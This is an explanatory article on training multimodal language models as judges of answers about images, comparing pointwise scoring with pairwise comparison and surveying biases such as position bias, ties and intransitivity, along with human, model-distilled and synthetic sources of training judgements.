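# Training multimodal language models to judge answers using pointwise and pairwise critiques

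## What does it mean for a model to judge an answer about an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A user gives it a photograph, a chart or a scanned page and a question, and it writes an answer. A judge is a model that evaluates another model's response; some papers call it a critic or an evaluator. When the response concerns an image, the judge is now usually a vision-language model. It receives the image, the question and the response, and it writes a score or a preference, often with reasons. Developers use judges to compare models and to provide feedback for training new ones.

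LLaVA is an early example of an open vision-language model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it joins an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna. The encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, Z. A matrix W converts these into new vectors, H = W · Z, which have the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model can then process the image and question as one sequence and predict the answer piece by piece. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 images with captions, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and requests about images, each with an answer to copy. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The same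 procedure produces a judge if the example outputs are judgements instead of answers.

### Why not match strings, or ask people?

Benchmarks for questions about images traditionally counted an answer as correct if it matched a stored human answer, and captioning benchmarks measured how much wording a caption shared with a reference caption. This works tolerably when models answer in a word or two, but it can fail on longer answers. In *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that takes images, which kind of watercraft was underneath an airplane in a picture. GPT-4V answered in a full sentence that they were sailboats. Exact matching marked this wrong because the benchmark's stored answer was "sailboat".

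Wu and colleagues then drew 20 questions from each of several benchmarks and marked the answers both automatically and by hand, for GPT-4V and for Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba. Three of the benchmarks show the problem clearly:

| Benchmark | GPT-4V, automatic | GPT-4V, by hand | Qwen-VL-Chat, automatic | Qwen-VL-Chat, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0% | 16 of 20 | 85% | 15 of 20 |
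| OKVQA | 5% | 18 of 20 | 38% | 16 of 20 |
| OCR-VQA | 0% | 20 of 20 | 70% | 19 of 20 |

Twenty questions are too few to say which model is better when the hand counts differ by one or two, but they are enough to show that the zeros reflect GPT-4V's wordiness and not its errors. Wu and colleagues concede that prompts demanding a particular output format might have helped, which is fair for questions with one-word answers but not when the user wants a paragraph.

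When a model's answer is a paragraph long, the older metrics produce a number that is hard to interpret. *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a parody of the Mona Lisa with a dachshund's head. A model recognised the joke and described it in detail, and its description scored 0.372 on ROUGE-1 and 0.222 on METEOR, two standard measures of similarity to a reference text. A developer can't tell from either figure whether the model understood the parody, or what it left out.

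People can judge these answers, and researchers still check every other method against human marking. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call it "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and later projects support this. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for judges, researchers hired experts in general topics, mathematics and each of 30 academic subjects, and offered $250 per hour. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project that collected human rankings of model responses, needed more than 50 annotators and 8 research experts. The project used people because even GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, did significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses, though its researchers acknowledge that the cost makes human annotation hard to scale. Lee and colleagues also point out that human evaluators have biases of their own.

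### Verdicts, critiques and the toy train

A judge's output can include a verdict, which is the score or preference, and a critique, which is the written reasons that accompany the verdict.

Verdicts come in two main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response on a scale. In pairwise ranking, it decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better, or that they tie. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a photograph of a toy train in a park and a question about what specifics are visible. One response describes a small train with four red cars travelling on a track, with potted plants nearby. The other describes much the same scene but says the train has six cars, when it has four. Because the two responses share most of their content, a metric based on word overlap would have trouble separating them.

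In the pointwise version, the judge receives only the four-car response. Its critique describes the response as generally accurate and notes that it mentions the four red cars, the park and the plants. The critique then lists details that a fuller description could add, such as the building and the wooden fence. This list also includes the fact that the train is stationary rather than travelling, even though the response is wrong on this point and needs correcting. The critique ends with "Final Score: 85."

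In the pairwise version, the six-car response is Response A and the four-car response is Response B. The critique judges B better, mainly because B correctly describes four red cars, while A "inaccurately states that there are six cars". It also notes that B is less repetitive. It doesn't mention that both responses wrongly describe the train as moving, since a shared fault is no reason to prefer either response.

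The two responses and the label marking B as better form a preference pair. The label can come from a person or a model, and the source matters because agreement with a model's labels is not the same as agreement with people.

A judge may also receive a reference answer, which is assumed to be good, and compare the response with it. In the train example, the reference might state that the train has four cars and is standing still, so the judge would have these facts in writing as well as in the picture. Zheng and colleagues treated this as a third way of judging, alongside comparing pairs and grading single answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three. The guide recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Xiong and colleagues count scoring against a fixed reference as a form of pointwise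 scoring. This classification is simpler, since the judge still evaluates only one response.

The format of the judgement depends mostly on the prompt. In the guide's pointwise template, the judge writes its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise template, the judge compares two responses and says which is better. Some researchers also supply a rubric, a written description of what to look for and sometimes of what each score means. In the Mona Lisa example, the rubric's criteria were whether the response understood the parody and made appropriate comparisons with the original.

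### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a judge is to evaluate finished models by running several on the same questions, judging their responses and comparing the totals. The other uses apply the judge's verdicts to a model that is still in development. The model that answers the user's question is called the policy model, to distinguish it from the judge.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A judge can supply the reward. If the policy model writes both descriptions of the train and the judge scores the four-car description higher, training shifts the policy model towards similar descriptions. A judge that miscounted the cars would shift it towards the other description instead. Developers can also collect the judge's choices as preference pairs and train the policy model to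 favour the response the judge preferred in each pair.

In best-of-N, the policy model generates N responses to a question, and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest. The policy model itself doesn't change. Running the judge takes extra computation for every question, and the benefit depends on whether any of the N responses is good and whether the judge can identify it.

A judge can itself be trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward based on its verdicts, for instance when they match a known preference. The same terms can therefore refer to training the judge or to training the policy model with the judge's help.

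### From captions to the image itself

The first models used to judge answers about images could not take images as input. In April 2023 the strongest available judge was a text-only version of GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues gave it a written description of each image, along with a question and two answers. LLaVA had written one answer from the image, and GPT-4 had written the other from the description. GPT-4 then rated both for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, gave each an overall score from 1 to 10, and explained its ratings. On 90 questions about 30 photographs, LLaVA's score was 85.1% of GPT-4's. That figure should be read with some caution because GPT-4 had written one of the two answers it was scoring.

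Other benchmarks worked similarly. For *VisIT-Bench* (2023), GPT-4 chose between two responses using a description of the image detailed enough to address the instruction. For *HallusionBench* (2023), which tests whether models invent things about images, GPT-4 only compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or unclear. Even on this simple task, its marks varied between runs with the randomness setting at zero, so *HallusionBench* averaged the results of three runs.

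A judge that works from a description can use only what the description mentions. If a caption of the toy train omits the number of cars, the judge has no basis for choosing between four and six. Lee and colleagues also point out that when another model writes the caption, any mistake in it carries over into the verdict, and each judgement takes more than one model call.

GPT-4V could judge an answer from the image itself, without a written description. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (November 2023) tested it as a judge on 100 captioned images in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*. They wrote a false version of each caption by changing a detail, such as a colour, a number or a place name. For a still from the film *The Prince of Egypt*, GPT-4V gave the true caption 92 out of 100. It gave "The Prince of China" 55, the same score as a human marker, with the explanation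 that the setting and clothing did not match Chinese culture or history.

When GPT-4V compared the two captions directly, it agreed with people on 95% of the images. When it scored each caption separately and the higher score won, agreement was 86%. Chance would give 33%, since a tie was also possible. Both figures are high, but the case was easy, since one caption was right and the other contained a planted mistake. On pairs of computer-generated images, where even experts sometimes needed minutes to find the better one, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement only a little above 50%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) soon tested a wider range of tasks and models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and found that judges agreed with people much more closely in pairwise ranking than in scoring.

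GPT-4V was a closed model that customers could use only through OpenAI's service. Researchers began to train open judges in 2024. Lee and colleagues released Prometheus-Vision, the first open vision-language model trained for judging, in January. It scores single responses against a rubric the user supplies. LLaVA-Critic followed in October and handles both pointwise scoring and pairwise ranking.

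### Why train a judge at all?

Many people use a strong commercial model as a judge by writing a prompt for it. One argument for training a separate judge is cost. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus*, the text-only forerunner of Prometheus-Vision, that using GPT-4 to evaluate four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000 at 2023 prices. The bill grows with every model version a developer wants to test. An open judge has no fee per judgement, though it still needs hardware to run on.

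Control over the judge is a stronger argument, because price cuts do not weaken it. Kim and colleagues object that companies update closed models on their own schedule, so an evaluation may give a different result when repeated later. Companies also withdraw models entirely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 6 December 2024 as the shutdown date for the preview version of GPT-4V that outside developers used. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that on 14 January 2027 it would also shut down two dated versions of GPT-4o, the model that wrote many of the judgements used to train LLaVA-Critic. Once a judge is gone, nobody can score a new model in exactly the way the old ones were scored. A downloaded judge stays available and changes only if its user changes it.

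A user may want to judge answers by custom criteria, such as whether they suit a child or are playful, as well as by general helpfulness. GPT-4 could already follow such rubrics, so the need for custom criteria is a reason to avoid off-the-shelf open models rather than closed judges. In early trials by Kim and colleagues, even the largest open model tested, with 70 billion parameters, applied a custom rubric less well than proprietary models did. Lee and colleagues found that scores from open vision-language models not trained as judges correlated poorly with scores from people and GPT-4V.

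Training a policy model can also require a very large number of judgements. Xiong and colleagues had their judge compare every response to a question with every other response, in both orders, to even out any effect of the order. K responses therefore need K × (K − 1) comparisons. Five responses to each of 10,000 questions would need 200,000 judgements, and the policy model's responses change as it learns, so each round of training needs a new set. Human annotators at expert rates would cost too much for this, and a commercial judge charges for every call.

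## How does scoring one answer differ from comparing two?

Scoring five responses to each of 10,000 questions would take 50,000 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 200,000. Developers still use comparisons because a judge that gives two answers the same score can often pick the better one when it sees them together. Besides requiring more calls, a comparison reveals little about the quality of either answer alone, and its verdict may depend on which answer came first. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from judges of text, and experiments with images confirm only some of it.

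### What a score can express

A score applies to a single response, so a developer can store it and later compare it with scores for newer responses. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) relies on this for its public ranking of image classifiers that explain each prediction with a list of visual concepts. Five open vision-language models, given the image, score each explanation from 1 to 9. When someone submits a new classifier, the models score only its explanations. If the ranking used pairwise comparisons, the new classifier's place would depend on which other classifiers it was compared with.

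Scores can also be low for every candidate. If both descriptions of the toy train score 20 out of 100, the developer knows that neither is fit to use.

The meaning of a score depends on the judge, though. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 text judges on 5,000 prompts, each with one response marked as chosen and one marked as rejected in an existing dataset. On a ten-point scale, the open model Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8, so a 7 from this judge does not mean the response is good. Scores also changed from run to run. With some randomness in the judges' output, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

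Multimodal judges bunch their scores too. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM mostly gave scores around 4 out of 5, while GPT-4V spread its scores more evenly. Bunched scores produce ties. In the text experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, Llama 70B scored the chosen response higher in 50.1% of pairs on a five-point scale and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied on more than 40% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced ties to about 27%.

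A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score text responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and tied on 66.5% of comparisons between similar responses. Landesberg illustrates the effect of ties with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74 instead of the available 0.90.

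In the same experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in its scores was between prompts. A judge can therefore have a respectable overall correlation because it agrees with the reference about which prompts get good answers, yet still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt.

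One remedy uses the probabilities behind the printed score. Before a judge writes "4", it assigns a probability to every possible score, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities gives a finer score. Suppose it gives one response a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another response 60% and 40%. Both would usually come out as 4, but the averages are 4.1 and 4.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that these averages matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores on average for most judges, by up to five percentage points. The method requires access to the probabilities, which closed models don't always provide. It also failed with Prometheus-v2, a text model trained as a judge, because that model did not follow the new prompt.

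### What a comparison adds and loses

Comparing two answers doesn't require a scoring scale. In the toy train example, the judge only has to detect that one description gives the wrong number of cars, without deciding how many points to deduct for the error.

A pairwise verdict leaves out how good either answer is. "B is better" or "tie" may describe two excellent answers or two useless ones. Karadag and colleagues gave people separate choices for "equally good" and "equally bad" when asking them to compare explanations. They merged the two into a single tie label when checking the judges, because the judges' scores could only be equal or unequal.

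When comparing two answers, judges may also avoid ties they should declare. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four text judges pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The prompt asked only how well the responses followed the instructions. The judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. Some of those matches occur only because a judge's scores are bunched together, which also produces ties between unequal answers.

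Comparisons can also contradict one another. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Verdicts that break this rule are called intransitive. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models judge text and found intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also studied text, used a broader definition that includes contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. These ties accounted for most of the violations in that study. They are easier to excuse than cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

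### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first, and its verdict may favour that place in the prompt. This is position bias. Swapping the answers and asking again exposes it. Suppose the six-car description comes first in one run and second in the next:

| First run | Second run | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Second is better | First is better | The four-car description wins in both orders |
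| Second is better | Second is better | The winner changes with the order |
| Tie | Tie | The tie holds in both orders |
| Tie | First or second is better | The order affects whether there is a winner |

Verdicts about images often change when the two answers swap places. When Karadag and colleagues had their five judges compare explanations directly, swapping the order changed the verdict in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the judge. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had models compare pairs of web pages and told them to ignore the order. GPT-4.1 still picked whichever page came second in 15.8% of pairs, and whichever came first in 0.9%. Pairs that experts had marked as ties were no more common among the inconsistent verdicts, so close calls alone don't explain the inconsistency.

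A changed verdict can also be random noise. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs, without favouring either position. *WebDevJudge* reports a similarly even split for Claude Sonnet 4, which picked the first position both times in 5.7% of pairs and the second both times in 4.7%. GPT-4.1's lopsided figures are much clearer evidence of bias. For text, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that, when ties were not allowed, four judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, the top of which is about what coin flips would give.

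A judge can show little position bias on average and still change many of its verdicts when the responses are swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of text judges, found only a small average lean towards the first response, but just 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders. On general questions about images in 25 languages, the average difference was 15.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Critic and 2.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model of similar size. On questions about charts, both were around 2 points. This measure can miss unstable verdicts. GPT-4.1's agreement with experts on the web pages differed by only 0.3 points between the orders, although one verdict in six changed. The better page was in the first position about as often as the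 second, so most of the errors cancelled out.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders, count an answer as the winner only if it wins twice, and record everything else as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and creates more ties, which can then contradict one another. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues avoid some of these ties by adding each answer's probability of winning across the two orders. If A has a 55% chance of winning in one order and 30% in the other, while B has 35% and 60%, the totals are 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, so B wins. *TrustJudge*, which uses this tie-breaker and a related one, cut intransitive results from 15.2% to 4.4% with a Llama judge of 70 billion parameters.

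Training can also reduce position bias. *VisionQ* (2026) describes a judge trained to compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, which it sees together in one composite image. When the researchers shifted the outputs by one position, the trained judge's choice moved with the output on 58% of questions, compared with 37% for the model before training. On the other 42%, the trained judge's choice still did not follow the output. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem because the prompt contains only one response.

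### Turning scores into preferences, and preferences into scores

When a judge scores two responses separately, the scores imply a preference for the higher-scored response, or a tie if they are equal. This may differ from the preference the judge would give if it saw both responses together. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens with text, counting a conflict whenever the two results differed, including when only one was a tie. Llama-3.1-70B's results conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. Weighted scores and the new tie-breaking reduced this to 14.9%. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that explicitly training a judge to be consistent across the two formats also reduces such conflicts.

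When several judges score the answers, the result can depend on whether their scores are combined before or after being converted into preferences. Karadag and colleagues combined the same scores from five judges in two ways. When they turned each judge's scores into a vote for one explanation or a tie and took the majority, the result matched 51.5% of people's clear preferences. Adding up the scores first and then comparing the totals raised this to 70.7%. Voting discards how far apart the scores are, and it produced a tie whenever no option had a majority.

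Going from preferences to scores takes a model of how scores produce preferences. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a number r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The sigmoid function turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. Suppose r_A is 1.2 and r_B is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is better is 0.69. If the label in the preference pair says that A is better, the training loss is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37, and training reduces it by moving r_A and r_B further apart. If the label says B is better, the loss is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, and training moves r_A and r_B in the opposite direction, with a gradient about twice as large.

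Developers can use the formula to rank several models by fitting one number to each from a large set of comparisons. They can also train a neural network to output r for any response, including responses it has never seen. This network is a scalar reward model, a judge that outputs only a number.

These numbers look like pointwise scores, but because they come from comparisons, they don't show whether the responses are any good. The formula uses only the difference between them, so 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The model also can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same number. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so developers usually drop them or count them as half a win for each side.

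### The cost of choosing among five

Suppose a policy model has written five answers and the developer wants the best one.

| Method | Calls for 5 answers | Calls for N answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 5 | N | A score for every answer |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 20 | N × (N − 1) | A preference for every pair |
| Knockout, one order per match | 4 | N − 1 | One winner |
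| Compare each answer with a fixed reference | 5 | N | Each answer's result against the reference |

The knockout takes the fewest calls, but it doesn't rank the losers, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Running each match in both orders raises the total to eight calls. A comparison prompt is also longer than a scoring prompt because it contains two answers, so the number of calls understates the extra compute that comparing takes. Scoring a sixth answer takes one more call, while comparing it with the other five in both orders takes ten.

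Fixed-reference comparison has a pairwise format but evaluates only one response per call, so it shares some strengths of scoring. The results can be reused as long as the reference stays the same, and every candidate can fail. Both descriptions of the toy train should lose to a correct reference, because both say the train is moving. Like a coarse scale, the method leaves two losing answers unranked unless the judge also gives the margin of each loss. Position bias can also return, because the prompt contains two answers.

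### The same judge in both formats

Figures from different experiments can make comparison look better than it is. In *Judge Anything*, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had five judges both score and compare answers about images, video and audio. With a checklist for each question, the judges' combined verdicts matched people's choices in 66.6% of comparisons and people's exact scores in 42.8% of cases. But scores had five possible values and comparisons had only three possible outcomes, so scores were harder to match.

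Li and colleagues ran a fairer test with the web pages. The same models judged the same 654 pairs in both formats, and the higher total score decided the preference in each. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with experts:

| Judge | Screenshot, scored separately | Screenshot, compared | Screenshot and code, scored separately | Screenshot and code, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
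| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 62.1 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5 | 59.6 | 50.0 | 66.4 |

Every judge did better comparing two pages than scoring each separately, by roughly 4 to 9 points with screenshots alone and 9 to 16 points with screenshots and code. The judges still gave each page detailed scores when they saw both, so the gain came from seeing the pages together. Separate scoring improved substantially when the judges answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead of using a five-point scale.

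Text experiments suggest that ties explain much of the gap. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five judges could tell when a response used information about the user appropriately. Each of its 403 pairs contained an appropriate response and a flawed one. When the judges scored each response separately, the appropriate one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the flawed one scored higher in about 1%. When the judges compared the two directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of separate scoring to about 81%, which is still below 89.0%, so direct comparison found real differences that separate scoring missed.

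Landesberg found the same with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of text responses. Ties fell from 59.8% with scores to 3.9% with comparisons. When the scores tied but one response was better according to the reference, GPT-5 nearly always chose a winner by comparing the two, and 78.5% of those choices were right. But in a stricter test, where the judge picked the best of four responses, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring once the cost of the longer prompts was taken into account. This was true both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A developer who plans to use best-of-N therefore can't rely on results from pairs alone.

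A judge with strong position bias can be less accurate when comparing two answers than when scoring each separately. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tested judges on recorded conversations, presented as audio or text. On pairs with a clear difference in quality, separate scores from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified the better conversation 94.3% of the time. When the same model compared the two directly, it tended to pick whichever came first, and its accuracy fell to 55.0%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B was about equally accurate in both formats, at 90.3% with separate scores and 91.0% with direct comparisons.

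The case against comparison is strongest when answers differ in style. Tripathi and colleagues recorded four text judges' preferences between pairs of responses, then had the losing response rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the responses, and 9% when they scored them separately. A reversal isn't always a mistake, since style can matter to a reader. The researchers also ran a version in which a program could check whether responses followed three formatting instructions. Making the response that broke the instructions more assertive hardly affected the scores, but it made comparisons much less accurate, at least when the response broke only one or two of the three instructions.

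These results need not conflict with those from the web pages. Seeing two answers together makes any difference between them easier to notice, which helps only when the difference matters. The style experiments involved no images, so they don't show whether a confident but wrong description of a picture would gain as much from a comparison. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that comparison amplifies text judges' preference for long and authoritative answers. They proposed having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This improved comparisons on a test designed to mislead judges and beat separate scoring on an ordinary test.

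## Where do the training judgements come from?

Developers train a judge on responses that already have verdicts. They can get the verdicts from people or a stronger model, or construct pairs of responses in which they know which one is worse. The judge learns to favor whatever qualities the verdicts reflect. For example, if annotators comparing descriptions of a toy train chose the one that gave the right number of cars, the judge learns to favor accuracy, but if they chose the one they enjoyed reading, it learns to favor enjoyable writing.

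Researchers collected several of the datasets below to train policy models. The same preference pairs can also train a judge.

### Asking people

For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 human preferences to train LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA improved by reinforcement learning. They had their own model write alternative final responses to existing conversations about images, then paid crowdworkers to compare these responses two at a time. The preferences cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

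Workers first chose the response with fewer hallucinations, which are claims that the image or real-world knowledge doesn't support. If they judged the two responses tied on this, they chose the more helpful one. The label doesn't record which criterion decided a pair, so a judge is trained on the same label whether the losing response invented a person or was only a little vague.

The workers also received sample answers, and one of these has the wrong label. In a comparison of two responses about a cat asleep on a couch, Response 1 is marked as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, Response 1 misplaces the cat's paws and Response 2 matches the image. This error in the instructions shows why written reasons are useful, since a reader with only the label would have to check the photograph to find the mistake. It doesn't show how many of the 10,000 training labels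 are wrong.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, objected to ranking whole responses in the first place. Two long descriptions of an image usually have different strengths and different errors, so annotators often can't agree on which is better. Both may also be wrong, in which case the label marks a winner without revealing the right answer. Yu and colleagues break down the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as

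Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the quality people actually prefer, such as accuracy. Y_s is a superficial feature that correlates with it, such as a word the better model uses often. Y_n is random variation in wording. Training should pick up Y_p, but a ranking label doesn't show which part of the difference made one answer win.

In one dataset, annotators corrected responses instead of ranking them. For example, if a response says that a toy train with four cars has six, the annotator changes "six" to "four" and leaves the rest alone. The original and corrected versions form a preference pair with almost no difference in style. The dataset has about 1,400 such pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrected passages in a response of 64 words. Wrong objects account for 41% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20% and wrong numbers for 17%.

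Yu and colleagues trained policy models on this data and, for comparison, on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF preferences. Training on 200 of their corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as using all 2,200 preferences. Part of the advantage may have come from the choice of responses. According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), the LLaVA-RLHF responses came from a LLaVA model and the RLHF-V responses from Muffin, which is also the model that Yu and colleagues were training. Their annotators were therefore correcting that model's own mistakes. The experiment didn't involve training a judge, and a judge trained only on corrections would have no examples of pairs in which both responses are accurate but one is more useful.

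Votes from the public measure something broader. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, describe a website where users upload an image, ask a question and see answers from two models side by side. They vote for the better one, and can add a reason. Over 102 days the site collected 8,076 votes:

| Vote | Number |
|---|---|
| Left answer better | 2,932 |
| Right answer better | 2,839 |
| Tie | 979 |
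| Both bad | 1,326 |

The split between left and right is nearly even, so the voters show no sign of an overall position bias. One vote in six was for "both bad". Nobody told users to put accuracy first or to check the image closely, so their votes record which answer satisfied them. In 1,440 cases the models weren't anonymous, so a model's reputation may also have influenced the vote.

Two experts reviewed 100 of these comparisons and agreed with the users 72.5% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.59. A judge that always matched the experts' choices would therefore still disagree with the users on more than a quarter of those samples.

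*MM-RLHF* is the most elaborate human-annotated dataset in this group. Its researchers began with 10 million questions, grouped them by image similarity, and sampled about 30,000 across image understanding, video and safety. Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image question. Annotators then scored every response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, gave reasons for the scores, and ranked the responses overall. The rankings produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

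This took two months. Questions that called for a long answer about an image took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 questions of that type alone took nearly 1,300 hours. Scoring each quality separately does solve one problem with the LLaVA-RLHF labels, because a developer can see whether a response lost on accuracy or on helpfulness.

Ties would have wasted some of that effort, so annotators broke them by writing a correct response when all the responses were equally poor, or by adding deliberate errors to one when all were equally good. Some of the human preference pairs in MM-RLHF therefore contain differences that annotators created.

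Annotators tended to write short reasons for their verdicts, which made poor examples for a model learning to write critiques, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add anything speculative. The verdicts still come from people, but a judge trained on these critiques learns much of its wording from GPT-4o.

### Copying a stronger model

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used no human annotation. Its dataset covers more than 82,000 instructions, with responses from a pool of 12 models. GPT-4V rated the responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, and explained its ratings. Prometheus-Vision also learned from GPT-4V, which produced about 15,000 rubrics and 150,000 judgements that apply them. LLaVA-Critic's training data combines judgements by GPT-4o with preference pairs from existing datasets.

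These labels record the teacher's judgements. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with users' votes on their site. When GPT-4V could choose among all four options (either answer, a tie, or both bad), it agreed with the user 57% of the time. On votes that favoured one answer, agreement was 78%. It did badly on ties, and it sometimes failed to mark both answers as bad when they were.

A student model that copied GPT-4V perfectly would agree with its teacher 100% of the time and with these users 57% of the time. Perfect agreement with users isn't a realistic goal, since the experts didn't come close to it either. But a developer who tested the student only on new judgements by GPT-4V would see a perfect score and miss the disagreement with people.

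A student model doesn't have to repeat every error in its training data. If the teacher sometimes miscounts the cars on a train, in no particular direction, most of its labels still favour the right description, and the student can learn from those. But if the teacher consistently favours the longer answer, or the one shown second, nothing in the labels separates this bias from the task the student is supposed to learn.

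The teacher may also be judging questions that it can't answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to VLFeedback and LLaVA-Critic in *DT2IT-MRM*, because the teachers in both compared responses without seeing a reference answer. A teacher that miscounts the toy train's cars as six will prefer the description that says six, and will write a plausible critique of the other one. The student then learns from both the wrong verdict and the wrong reason. A correct reference answer would expose this mistake.

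Another danger is that the teacher's critiques may describe details the student can't detect. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, which processed images at 7.6 times their model's resolution. The model then mentioned far more objects, as its teacher did, but it also invented more of them, and the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. This experiment used descriptions rather than critiques, but a student judge could plausibly acquire the same habit. If the teacher's critique refers to small print that the student can't read, fine-tuning trains the student to write about small print anyway.

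### Building pairs with a known loser

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open vision-language model, on the best of its own judgements, without human preferences or a stronger teacher model. The model wrote the responses, deliberately made some of them worse, and judged the resulting pairs.

The 100,000 questions came from an existing training set for vision-language models, with at most 10,000 from any one part. For questions that call for a description or a long explanation, the model wrote two responses, then changed one or two details in one of them while keeping its length, structure and style. The label marks the unchanged response as better. In one example, the unchanged response describes a busy downtown with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys, while the altered one describes a quiet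 suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys.

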